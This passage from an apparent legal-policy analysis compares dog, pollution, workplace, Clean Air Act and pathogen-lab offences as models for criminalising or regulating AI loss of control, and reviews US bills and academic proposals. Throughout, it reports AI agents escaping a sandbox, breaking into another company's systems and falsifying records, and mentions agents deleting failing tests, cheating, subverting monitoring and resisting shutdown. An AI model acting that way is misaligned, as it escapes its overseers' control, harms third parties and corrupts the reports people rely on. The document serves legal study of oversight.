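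The Supreme Court of Oklahoma took a much narrower view of public nuisance in 2021. A trial judge had found that Johnson & Johnson's marketing of painkillers created a public nuisance, and had ordered the company to pay $465 million towards the state's response to opioid addiction. The Supreme Court reversed the order, saying that Oklahoma had limited public nuisance to crimes and conflicts over property, that the company had no control over its drugs after selling them, and that nuisance law could otherwise make manufacturers liable for their products forever. The American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits, similarly objects that lawyers have turned public nuisance into a "super tort" that lets them avoid proving fault or causation (ATRA, 2025).

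The Oklahoma court's reasoning about control does little to help OpenAI, because Johnson & Johnson had sold its drugs to others, whereas OpenAI was still running the agents itself. The argument would be stronger for a developer that had published a model's weights. OpenAI could make better use of the court's point that nuisance law grew out of property disputes and is a poor way to regulate a whole industry. It could add that California's legislature has already passed a law on frontier AI and chose to make loss of control reportable only when somebody is hurt. The state would reply that a law about reporting doesn't authorise anyone to run an unsafe test.

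Some case law treats a threat as a nuisance before it does any harm. Superfund did not let New York get an injunction against Shore Realty, the company with the leaking tanks on Long Island, so the state relied on public nuisance for the order to clean up the site. The appeal court upheld the order, holding that the release or threatened release of hazardous waste into the environment interferes with a public right and that the landowner was responsible regardless of fault. Courts have long known what chemical waste does to a water supply, however, and they have no similar experience with escaped agents. A single escape that a developer stopped within the hour would probably not be a public nuisance, but more than 80 might be if California can prove that escapes are still happening and that the next one could easily reach something many people depend on.

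## Are there offences in which losing control is itself the crime?

Some offences come close to making loss of control itself the crime, but the prosecutor must also prove that there was some danger, or that something reached a place where it should not have been. In England, a dog owner can commit a crime when the dog gets loose and looks likely to bite, even if it bites nobody and the owner thought it was harmless. A company can commit a crime when its waste gets into a river, or when its cooling towers could spread disease. These offences combine features of both models. The prosecutor often doesn't have to prove carelessness, as under *Rylands*, and nobody has to be hurt, as with reckless endangerment.

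### Dogs

Under section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a dog's owner, and anyone else in charge of it at the time, can be guilty of an offence if the dog is "dangerously out of control". Under section 10(3), a dog is dangerously out of control whenever a reasonable person would have cause to fear that it will hurt somebody, even if it never does. The maximum sentence is six months in prison if nobody is hurt, five years if the dog injures someone and 14 years if the victim dies.

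The Court of Appeal held in *R v Bezzina* (1994) that dog owners' liability is strict. Of the three owners who appealed, one had let a Rottweiler off its lead and it attacked a teenager, another had let a dog roam, and the third had kept his dogs in a badly secured garage. Their beliefs about their dogs didn't matter, because the test is objective. The judges accepted that this puts a heavy burden on owners. For example, if a passing child is likely to poke a dog with a stick, the owner has to keep the dog on a lead or keep the child away.

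The Court of Appeal limited the owner's liability in *Robinson-Pierre v R* (2013). Police with a search warrant had broken open the front door of a London house, and the owner's pit bull attacked five officers in the house, the garden and the street. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter how the dog had got out, and the owner was sentenced to 22 months in prison. The appeal judges accepted that Parliament can make people guilty of a state of affairs they did nothing to cause, but didn't think it had done so in this Act. The prosecutor must prove that something the owner did or failed to do, "with or without fault", made a more than minimal contribution to that state of affairs.

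The owner won his appeal, but the judges thought that a properly directed jury would probably have convicted him for making no attempt to control the dog before it reached the street. He had come out of the house while the dog was attacking an officer in the garden.

Under a similar offence for AI, a developer might have Robinson-Pierre's defence if a foreign intelligence service broke through good security and stole a model. OpenAI would not have had that defence in July, because it set the agents' tasks and built the sandbox. Its decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June looks more like the owner's inaction in the garden.

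The victim's carelessness is no defence. ICLR's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Watson* (2021) describes a postal worker who put his fingers through a letterbox without using the peg his employer had provided for houses with dogs. A dog bit him, and the High Court held that his lack of care was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents broke into a company could not use the company's weak security as a defence. An owner has a defence if somebody else was in charge of the dog and the owner reasonably believed that person was fit to look after it. A developer that had lent its model to an outside testing firm would want a similar defence.

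The offence of having a dog dangerously out of control originally covered only public places. A narrower offence covered dogs whose owners let them onto private land where the dogs weren't permitted. The *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* extended the main offence to any place in England or Wales. An owner can now commit it in their own home, unless the person at risk is a trespasser or the owner believes they are. *Rylands* is narrower because it requires the dangerous thing to leave the defendant's premises. An AI offence without that requirement could cover agents that had left their sandbox but were still inside the developer's network.

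The Act is also a weaker model because the danger must be of injury. A dog that only digs up a neighbour's garden is outside section 3, and so would be an agent that only steals data. Danger is easier to recognise in dogs, since most people know what an aggressive one looks like. Even where there was no warning, the bite itself could provide grounds for expecting injury, as the court held in *Rafiq v Folkes* (1997), where a dog sitting on a shop counter bit a customer. If an AI agent had not yet hurt anybody, a prosecutor would need some recognisable sign that it was about to, and there is little shared experience of what that would be.

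### Pollution

Water pollution offences depend on whether the pollutant reached the water. Section 85 of the Water Resources Act 1991 made it an offence to cause or knowingly permit polluting matter to enter a river or other protected water. Natural Resources Wales' *Environmental Permitting Regulations offences* lists the present equivalent, which is causing or knowingly permitting a discharge except as a permit allows. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecutor need not prove that anybody was in danger, or even that the substance was poisonous. In a 2004 case, cream that discoloured a brook was enough.

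The leading case on fault is *Alphacell v Woodward*, in which dirty water from a paper factory's settling tanks overflowed into a river after vegetation clogged the pumps meant to prevent it. ICLR's *Alphacell Ltd. Appellants and Woodward Respondent* (1972) records that the owners did not know about the overflow and had not been negligent. The House of Lords upheld the conviction anyway. Lord Salmon, quoted in e-lawresources' *Alphacell Ltd v Woodward [1972] AC 824*, reasoned that much pollution would go unpunished if prosecutors had "the often impossible onus" of proving intention or negligence.

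This is a good argument for strict liability where the evidence has been lost. It applies less clearly to AI agents, which can leave long records of what they did and why. Outside investigators were able to reconstruct much of the July attack from the agents' written reasoning. But they could do this only because OpenAI gave them access, and their evidence was imperfect because some agents had falsified records. A prosecutor who relied on the developer's goodwill for evidence would be in much the same position as Lord Salmon's river inspectors.

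The House of Lords' decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998) shows that a company can "cause" pollution even if a stranger lets it out. The company kept diesel in a tank with a wall around it to catch spills, but for convenience had run a pipe over the wall to a drum outside. The tap had no lock, and in March 1995 somebody opened it and the whole tank drained into a river. Nobody found out who did it, though the company had local enemies and a public inquiry about a disputed footpath was due the next day.

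The company argued that it had done nothing and that whoever opened the tap had caused the pollution. Lord Hoffmann replied that keeping a tank full of diesel is doing something, and that one event can have two causes. He held that the court should ask whether the stranger's act was "a normal fact of life or something extraordinary". Vandalism is a normal fact of life, even if nobody could have predicted this particular vandal, but a terrorist attack would be extraordinary. This test is much harsher than the rule in *Rylands*, under which a stranger's malicious act can be a complete defence.

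In *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003), a milk tanker's tyre blew out on a motorway. The debris tore off a mudguard system, which knocked off a safety rail, which sheared a pipe, and about 4,000 litres of milk escaped. Some of it ran down a roadside drain into a brook. The company's technical director had never seen such a sequence of events, but the High Court held that the company had still caused the pollution, because a burst tyre is a normal fact of life.

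OpenAI's agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that flaw, but software regularly turns out to contain unknown flaws, so a court that applied *Empress* would probably treat it like the tyre. The agents' own decisions would not help OpenAI either. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused a death when an informed adult freely chose to inject it, and explained that *Empress* had not laid down general rules of causation for criminal law. An AI agent is not an informed adult in law, so its choices would not break the chain of causation in the same way.

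Some polluters have a defence. In *National Rivers Authority v Yorkshire Water Services Ltd*, an unknown person had unlawfully put solvent into a sewer, and it passed through the treatment works into a river, but a statutory defence protected the water company. A developer that offers an agent to the public has limited control over what users type, much as a sewage works has limited control over what people pour down their drains. The developer could reasonably ask for a similar defence if a user's hidden instructions caused the loss of control, but not if the developer's own test caused it.

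A polluter also had a defence in an emergency if they had acted to avoid danger to life or health, taken all reasonably practicable steps to minimise the pollution, and reported it to the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable. In the milk case, the High Court thought pulling over on the motorway could qualify as an emergency act. It quashed the conviction unless the Environment Agency chose to contest the other conditions before the magistrates.

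The offence of "knowingly permitting" pollution covers people who fail to act. They must know about the pollution, whereas a company can be guilty of causing pollution without knowing about it. The wording would apply well to a developer that discovered its agents inside somebody else's network and left them there. But if the diesel had stayed in the company's yard, there would have been no offence, however careless the company had been. A pollution rule for AI would likewise not cover agents that never reached anyone else's computers.

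### Risks at work

Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they don't expose people outside their workforce to risks to health or safety. An employer can breach this duty even if nothing escapes. Section 2 creates a similar duty towards employees.

The leading case on what counts as a risk began with an inspection of the cooling plant at the Science Museum in London (Hansard, 1989). Two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a serious pneumonia that spreads through water vapour, but nobody had fallen ill. The museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the Court of Appeal decided in 1993 that "risk" means the possibility of danger, and that requiring actual danger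 would lead to a "substantial emasculation" of the Act.

Later decisions confirmed that the possibility must be real. A headmaster won his appeal in *Regina v Porter* after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps, hurt his head and later died in hospital. The court noted that the playground had many other places to jump from and no record of accidents. The Act is not meant to remove all the risks of ordinary life.

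The prosecutor doesn't have to identify what the employer did wrong. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), a dumper truck tipped over and buried its driver. There were no witnesses and nobody established the precise cause, according to *R v Chargot* by the law firm CMS. The House of Lords held that proof of a risk arising from the work was enough. The employer then had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

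That defence is narrower than it sounds. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, courts usually weigh the risk against the difficulty and cost of removing it, and ask whether the difficulty and cost are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose isolating a test completely would cost £300,000 and prevent expected injuries that a court valued at £200,000. A developer that simply compared the two figures would not pay. Section 3 would probably require it to, because £300,000 is not grossly more than £200,000.

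Making defendants prove anything is controversial, because the prosecution normally has to prove everything. One reason for doing it here is that the employer knows what precautions it took and what others would have cost. But when the Court of Appeal approved this rule in *R v Davies* (2002), the offence carried only a fine. Parliament has since added up to two years in prison, which makes the rule harder to defend for individuals than for companies. American law also allows such rules within limits. In *Patterson v New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state require the accused to prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proved every element of the crime.

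Section 3 also avoids most of the difficulty of attributing an offence to a company. The duty belongs to the employer, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a senior manager had a guilty mind. LCCSA's *R v British Steel plc (1994)* (1994) summarises the decision that a company can be liable even if no senior manager contributed to the offence. The fines can be large. According to 2 Hare Court (2019), the car-parts manufacturer Faltec pleaded guilty and initially received fines totalling £1.6 million after two outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease infected four employees and a local resident, and a separate explosion injured an apprentice.

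This wording is not limited to physical machinery. A frontier developer that ran hacking tests in London would be an employer conducting an undertaking, and if a badly isolated test could plausibly disrupt a hospital, the developer could be exposing patients to a risk to their health. The prosecution would need evidence that the risk was real, which for now would be the hardest part, but it would not need to prove an escape, an injury or recklessness by an executive. Data theft alone would not count, since the Act protects only health and safety.

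### Toxic releases in the United States

The American Clean Air Act separates the duty to contain a hazard from the crime of endangering people with it. In 1990, six years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress gave the owners and operators of sites that handle extremely hazardous substances a general duty to identify the dangers of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. The duty applies before anything leaks, however much of a substance the site holds. The government can seek civil penalties of more than $100,000 a day for a breach. The same subsection states that it gives private people no right to sue for their injuries.

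Two crimes apply after a release. A person commits negligent endangerment by negligently releasing a listed substance into the outdoor air and negligently placing somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A first offence carries up to one year in prison. A person commits knowing endangerment by knowingly releasing such a substance while aware at the time of the danger to somebody else. This carries up to 15 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million for an organisation. A release that complies with a permit is not an offence, and a defendant charged with knowing endangerment can plead that the person at risk had freely consented to the foreseeable hazards of a job.

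In 2016 a delivery of sulphuric acid went into the wrong tank at a plant in Atchison, Kansas, and reacted with bleach to form a toxic cloud containing chlorine. More than 140 people sought medical attention. The plant's owner, MGP Ingredients, and its supplier, Harcros Chemicals, pleaded guilty to negligent violations of the Clean Air Act, and each paid a $1 million fine. Two companies can therefore be guilty over the same release, and a developer and its cloud provider might likewise both be guilty if an AI system escaped.

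Knowing endangerment is much harder to prove. In 2009 a jury acquitted the mining company W. R. Grace and three former executives of charges over asbestos that had come from a mine at Libby, Montana, and made hundreds of people ill. The case was unusually difficult because the mine had closed before the offence came into force, so prosecutors had to rely on later releases of asbestos.

Both crimes are concrete endangerment offences, which means somebody must actually have been in danger. Like most of the general endangerment offences, they would not have covered the July incident for that reason. The general duty is a better model for AI because it applies to how the site is run and reserves the crimes for cases in which people were nearly killed.

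### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Laboratory regulation comes closest to a rule triggered by loss of containment alone. American laboratories must register with the federal government before they handle "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. They must also have a plan for containing these agents. If one gets past the primary barriers of the containment area, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and send a written report within seven days, even if the agent infected no one and never left the building. Failing to notify can lead to a civil penalty, which the original statute capped at $500,000 for an organisation.

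In 2006, a worker in a Texas A&M University laboratory caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university failed to report it. The government learned of this the following year, after a campaigner obtained the university's records, and suspended the university's research on select agents. The university paid $1 million to settle. The penalty was for breaking the rules, including the duty to report, rather than for the infection.

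Britain's rules on the contained use of genetically modified organisms are slightly narrower. A laboratory commits a crime under the 1974 Act if it fails to tell the regulator immediately about a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard to health or the environment.

Two British escapes show why it helps to have a rule that doesn't require prosecutors to prove how a hazard escaped. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Prosecutors charged the university under the 1974 Act and suggested that the virus had travelled through a duct, but the court acquitted it. If the case had come after the Science Museum decision, prosecutors could have argued that the possibility of the virus escaping from the laboratory was enough to convict.

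In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains that served more than one laboratory. The laboratories had used the same strain, and no prosecution followed. AI developers, cloud companies and outside testers also share infrastructure, and each could say that the faulty part belonged to somebody else. The Pirbright case suggests that a law should specify in advance who is responsible for containment.

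### The offences compared

| Rule | What must happen | Must danger be proved? | Fault | What the defendant can plead | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Dogs Act, section 3 | A dog is dangerously out of control | Yes, but only grounds to expect injury | None, but the owner must have contributed | A fit person was in charge; the person at risk was a trespasser in the home | 6 months; 5 years for injury; 14 for death |
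| Water pollution, England and Wales | Polluting matter enters protected water | No | None for causing; knowledge for permitting | An extraordinary outside event; an emergency, if minimised and reported | 5 years |
| Health and Safety at Work Act, section 3 | The business exposes outsiders to a risk | Yes, but only the possibility of danger | None for the prosecution to prove | Everything reasonably practicable was done | 2 years; unlimited fine |
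| Clean Air Act, negligent endangerment | A listed substance is released into the air | Yes, imminent danger of death or serious injury | Negligence | The release complied with a permit | 1 year |
| Clean Air Act, knowing endangerment | A listed substance is released into the air | Yes, imminent danger of death or serious injury | Knowledge of the release and the danger | Compliance with a permit; consent to the hazards of a job | 15 years; $1 million for an organisation |
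| US select agent rules | A laboratory fails to report a release past the primary barriers | No | None for a civil penalty | The agent never passed the barriers | $500,000 for an organisation, before inflation |

### What would carry over to AI?

In OpenAI's case, the choice of triggering event would have changed the timing by weeks. Under a rule like the one for select agents, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when an internal team noticed some of the AI agents' early escapes. Under a rule like the one for rivers, the offence would have been complete by 11 July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. An offence modelled on the dog law or the Clean Air Act would probably not have applied, because nobody seems to have been at risk of injury.

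The boundary also needs to come from outside the company. If an AI system is out of control only when it exceeds limits that its developer chose, a developer can avoid the offence by setting very few limits. A dog owner can't do this, because the court decides what "dangerously out of control" means, and a factory doesn't choose where the riverbank is. Another organisation's computers would be a comparable boundary for AI, but a less clear one, because agents routinely contact other people's computers for legitimate reasons. The offence would have to depend on whether they had permission.

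Strict liability with a defence of having done everything reasonably practicable suits AI better than pure strict liability or recklessness. A prosecutor could use network records to prove the escape, and the developer would then have to show that its sandbox was as good as anyone could reasonably have made it. A developer that showed this would be acquitted, whereas under the pollution cases even a blameless company can be convicted. Whether this is fair depends on the penalty, because it is easier to justify fining a company that can't explain its precautions than imprisoning an engineer for the same failure.

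The emergency defence for polluters is also worth copying in part. Companies that have lost control of something dangerous have a reason to hide it, but a defence available only to those that contain the damage and report it promptly encourages them to come forward. The sentences for dog owners rise steeply with the harm, so the basic offence can cover minor incidents without punishing them as severely as deaths.

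The greatest difference is that there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI escape is. Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive [2019] EWCA Crim 520* records statistical evidence that an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease from a cooling tower would kill up to four in every 10,000 people exposed. Inspectors can test the water for bacteria, and American law lists hazardous chemicals by name. No comparable figure exists for how many people would die if 1,000 agents with a given level of hacking ability spent an hour on the open internet. Tests can measure how many software flaws a model can exploit, but not how likely it is to target a hospital.

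Until such measures exist, courts could apply an offence based on crossing a boundary more consistently than one based on danger, but it would also catch many harmless incidents, such as an agent reading one file on a server it had no permission to use. The pollution offence has the same fault, which is tolerable partly because regulators can respond to a small spill with a warning and save prosecutions for serious cases. To do this, a regulator must understand the hazard well enough to tell minor cases from serious ones.

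## How could an AI duty triggered by loss of control be drafted?

The drafter of a duty triggered by loss of control has to define the event and decide who owes the duty, whether fault matters and what defences a careful defendant has. The drafter must also choose the consequence, such as a report, an order to contain the system, liability for other people's costs or a punishment. These choices depend on one another. A law could reasonably require a report whenever an agent leaves its sandbox, but a criminal conviction on the same facts would be much harder to justify.

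Two bills in the US Congress and three proposals by researchers cover most of the options. None clearly makes losing control a crime in itself.

### Defining the event

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Its list of incidents resembles California's, except that "loss of control" of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. The July 2026 text doesn't define "loss of control". A model breaking into another company's systems would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report an agent that left its sandbox but stayed inside the developer's network, or one that ignored an instruction to stop editing a file.

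The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, has a longer definition, under which a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that subverts its monitoring, obtains its own weights without authorisation, or disobeys an instruction in a context involving critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context". Because these are only examples, the definition could also cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished. Such behaviour is common. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites a METR report that found frontier models routinely trying to cheat.

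The same definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's July test was plainly structured, so the company could rely on this exclusion. The government's better reply is that the attack on Hugging Face's servers took place outside the test, even though it started there. The government could also point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and argue that the agents were no longer in one once they reached the internet. That argument is weaker because the condition applies only to red-teaming, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". A drafter who wants to cover such escapes could avoid the dispute by excluding only what stays inside the test environment.

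An undefined "loss of control" may be clear enough for a duty to report but not for a crime, because courts tolerate vague wording least in criminal law. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), an English public nuisance case, Lord Bingham said that a law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. American courts strike down criminal statutes that fail a similar test. But in *Village of Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said it is more tolerant of laws that regulate businesses or carry only civil penalties. A business can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means.

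Wording based on risk can also fail. In *Johnson v United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit each crime and then estimate how dangerous that would be. The Court did not object to laws that require judging whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. An AI offence could therefore depend on whether a particular test was dangerous, but it would be more open to challenge if it depended on how dangerous such tests ordinarily are.

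The safest course is to define the event by facts that somebody can check in a log, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission from whoever controls it. "Permission" also needs a definition, because agents sometimes use public websites in ways that the sites' terms forbid. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused it. If an AI law followed that approach, an agent would count as having escaped if it used stolen credentials, but not if it only broke a website's terms.

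The definition must also deal with ignorance. OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face but didn't know about it. A law could treat a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing as unable to stop them. Otherwise a company with poor monitoring would be better off than one that noticed the problem and struggled to regain control.

### Who should owe the duty?

Both bills apply only to the makers of the most expensive models. The FRONTIER Act would require any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents, and would place further duties on companies with higher revenue and spending on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer others a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Kill Switch Act would therefore exempt a company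 that kept all its models for its own use, however dangerous they were.

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, would place criminal liability on a company that both developed and deployed the system. His definition of deployment includes internal use, so it would cover OpenAI's test. A customer who gave someone else's agent a reckless task would not be liable under his proposal. Krook would cover some of those customers with a separate offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, but admits that it might also cover people who do so for research.

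When several companies share the infrastructure for a test, as the laboratories at Pirbright shared their drains, the law could require them, before the test begins, to name one company responsible for containment.

Putting the duty on individual employees is riskier. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, reports one scholar's view that people who take on supervising an AI system should be liable for failing to interrupt it, if the law gives them that duty. Others answer that this works only if the supervisor has "actual meaningful control". An engineer on a night shift can't follow 1,200 agents. The staff who received the alert on 27 June had a real choice, but they were applying their employer's procedures. A company that fears prosecution could easily blame whoever was on call.

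### Does fault matter?

The House of Lords quashed Harry Goldstein's conviction for public nuisance in an appeal it decided together with *Rimmington*. Goldstein had posted a friend an envelope with some salt in it as a joke. The salt leaked at a sorting office, where staff feared that it was anthrax and evacuated the building. The conviction could not stand because the prosecution had not proved that Goldstein knew, or should have known, that the salt would escape in the post. Without this fault requirement, the leak and the evacuation would have been enough to convict him.

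Krook's strict liability offences would apply to developers whose agents create systemic risks, meaning large-scale damage to a society, an economy or its infrastructure. He argues that such damage is serious enough to be a wrong against the state, and that strict liability would make developers more vigilant. But a company that loses control of one agent for an hour has usually not put an economy at risk, so the offences would not cover most escapes. He also describes developers as responsible for "not putting in place proper safeguards". If prosecutors had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, the offences would be close to negligence. If they did not, the law would punish even a developer whose safeguards were as good as possible.

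Athina Sachoulidou, a Greek criminal lawyer, compares two ways the law could respond to the difficulty of using ordinary negligence offences for AI. Many people contribute to an AI system, its behaviour is hard to predict, and courts have few settled standards of care for judging the contributors.

One response is a doctrine of permissible risk, under which people who take all the required precautions aren't criminally responsible for the risk that remains. The law already allows cars and nuclear plants because they benefit society, even though they will sometimes harm people. If a well-isolated test still had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, a developer that ran it properly would commit no crime even if the agent got out. Sachoulidou accepts that some victims would have to put up with the harm. She also thinks it is hard to decide how much risk to permit while AI and its dangers are not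 yet normal, and that lawmakers should reconsider if the required precautions can no longer be trusted.

The alternative is a new abstract endangerment offence. One version, based on work by the German scholar Eric Hilgendorf, would punish anyone who releases an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards. Sachoulidou worries that this could discourage useful research and create too many crimes. She also questions who could draft it, because most EU member states don't develop AI and may lack the expertise, while the EU has only limited power to create crimes. She still concludes that legislators should act, after studying the industry properly.

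Hilgendorf's version would not fit the July incident, because nobody had released the research model, and the danger came from its hacking ability and a leaky sandbox, not from unlimited learning. A drafter could correct that, but could not so easily omit the doctrine of permissible risk, because a court can't decide whether safeguards are "sufficient" without knowing how much risk the law allows to remain. A workable endangerment offence would therefore probably need both responses.

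### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's model is section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a large organisation guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation can be guilty even if no manager knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

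The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The defendant could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm. Slabe calls this in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant has the burden of proof.

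He prefers it to Diamantis's proposal to treat the AI system as the company's employee. If the company were guilty of whatever its AI "employee" did, the quality of its safeguards wouldn't affect the verdict. A court would also need to find a guilty state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of conduct that may be hard to prove. Under Slabe's approach, a prosecutor would not need to prove intent or knowledge on the part of the agents. It also wouldn't matter whether the agents were acting for the company's benefit, as it would under section 199. That helps in a case like July's, where the agents were trying to cheat their own developer.

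American law has some similar rules. Slabe cites *United States v Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer could be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known of it, but being powerless to prevent it was a defence. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024.

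The harm threshold in Slabe's offence is a weakness for a duty that is supposed to begin when control is lost. An agent could spend an hour inside a hospital's network because of an obviously inadequate sandbox, and the developer would not be guilty if no harm followed. Slabe doesn't set a figure for the threshold, but he presumably intends one much lower than fifty casualties or a billion dollars, because he wants a criminal court to be able to judge OpenAI's precautions in July.

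Slabe's own models don't need a harm threshold. In English law, a person can commit fraud by lying for gain even if nobody believes the lie or loses money, so section 199 can apply without any loss. The American offence covering anti-money-laundering programmes doesn't require prosecutors to show that anyone laundered money. Slabe relies on harm partly so that prosecutors don't have to fit an AI system's conduct to the elements of some other crime. Using an escape recorded in a network log as the trigger would also avoid that problem.

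### Would strict liability convict careful companies?

Slabe objects to strict criminal liability mainly because it would condemn a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right. He thinks this would weaken the meaning of a conviction and deter useful work. He accepts strict liability for lesser regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

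If a single escape is enough for a conviction, even a careful company might be convicted in most years. Suppose it carries out 20,000 test runs a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. It can expect two escapes a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. A careless company whose sandbox leaks ten times as often can expect 20 escapes and is almost certain to have at least one, so convictions would do little to distinguish the two companies. A fixed charge for each escape would distinguish them, because the careless company would pay ten times as much on average.

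The Supreme Court of Canada found a compromise in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), where a city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish and the site polluted a creek and a river. The court held that for most public welfare offences, the prosecution need only prove the forbidden event, but defendants can escape conviction by proving they took all reasonable care. In a 1985 case about driving without a licence, it added that a legislature can't impose imprisonment for an offence that allows no such defence. Slabe's structure is very similar.

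A defence of reasonable precautions could protect a careless developer if the whole industry is careless. Several leading developers had escapes in 2026, so OpenAI might argue that its sandbox was normal. Krook points out that in English negligence law, professionals can usually rely on a practice that responsible colleagues accept, but only if the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. American courts take a similar view. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI statute should say expressly that following industry practice does not prove that precautions were reasonable, or it could require developers to take every reasonably practicable precaution, as British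 workplace law requires of employers.

With the burden of proof reversed, a court may also convict a careful company that kept poor records. This is a good reason to fine companies and reserve prison for people who knew about the danger.

### Reporting, containment and payment

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be $1 million a day.

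In OpenAI's case, much would depend on when the 72 hours started. If the alert of 27 June was enough, the report was due on 30 June, more than a week before the agents reached the open internet in July. A report on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, would have been 21 days late and could have cost the company up to $21 million. OpenAI would probably reply that its staff could have stopped the agents in June and so had not lost control of them. If the 72 hours started only when investigators connected the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, the announcement came before the bill's deadline.

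The bill also has rules that apply before anything goes wrong. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years would need an annual independent audit. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether it was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally. The assessors would report at least every six months.

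The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. This would help with an agent that resists shutdown, but it would have done little in July, when OpenAI had this ability but didn't know it should use it. A duty to monitor agents would have been more useful. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days, a longer deadline than the FRONTIER Act's. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day.

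The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a listed incident, and disobeying could cost $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use before any incident, but only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It measures catastrophe by the same casualty threshold as California's law. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed a suspension order could go to prison for up to ten years. In both bills, the heaviest penalties are for defying the government after a danger has come to light, not for letting an agent escape. Slabe supports better reporting but argues that reporting can't mark the developer's conduct as wrong.

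Neither bill makes a developer pay an outsider's response costs, but a drafter could add a payment rule modelled on Superfund.

A duty to report can expose a company to prosecution for what it reports, but American law has accepted this in other settings. In *California v Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers in accidents that damaged property to stop and leave their names, even though this could help convict them. Companies have less protection than drivers, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals. The engineers who write the report do have that right, so a statute might bar the use of their own statements against them.

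Congress has passed neither bill, though both have sponsors from both parties. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

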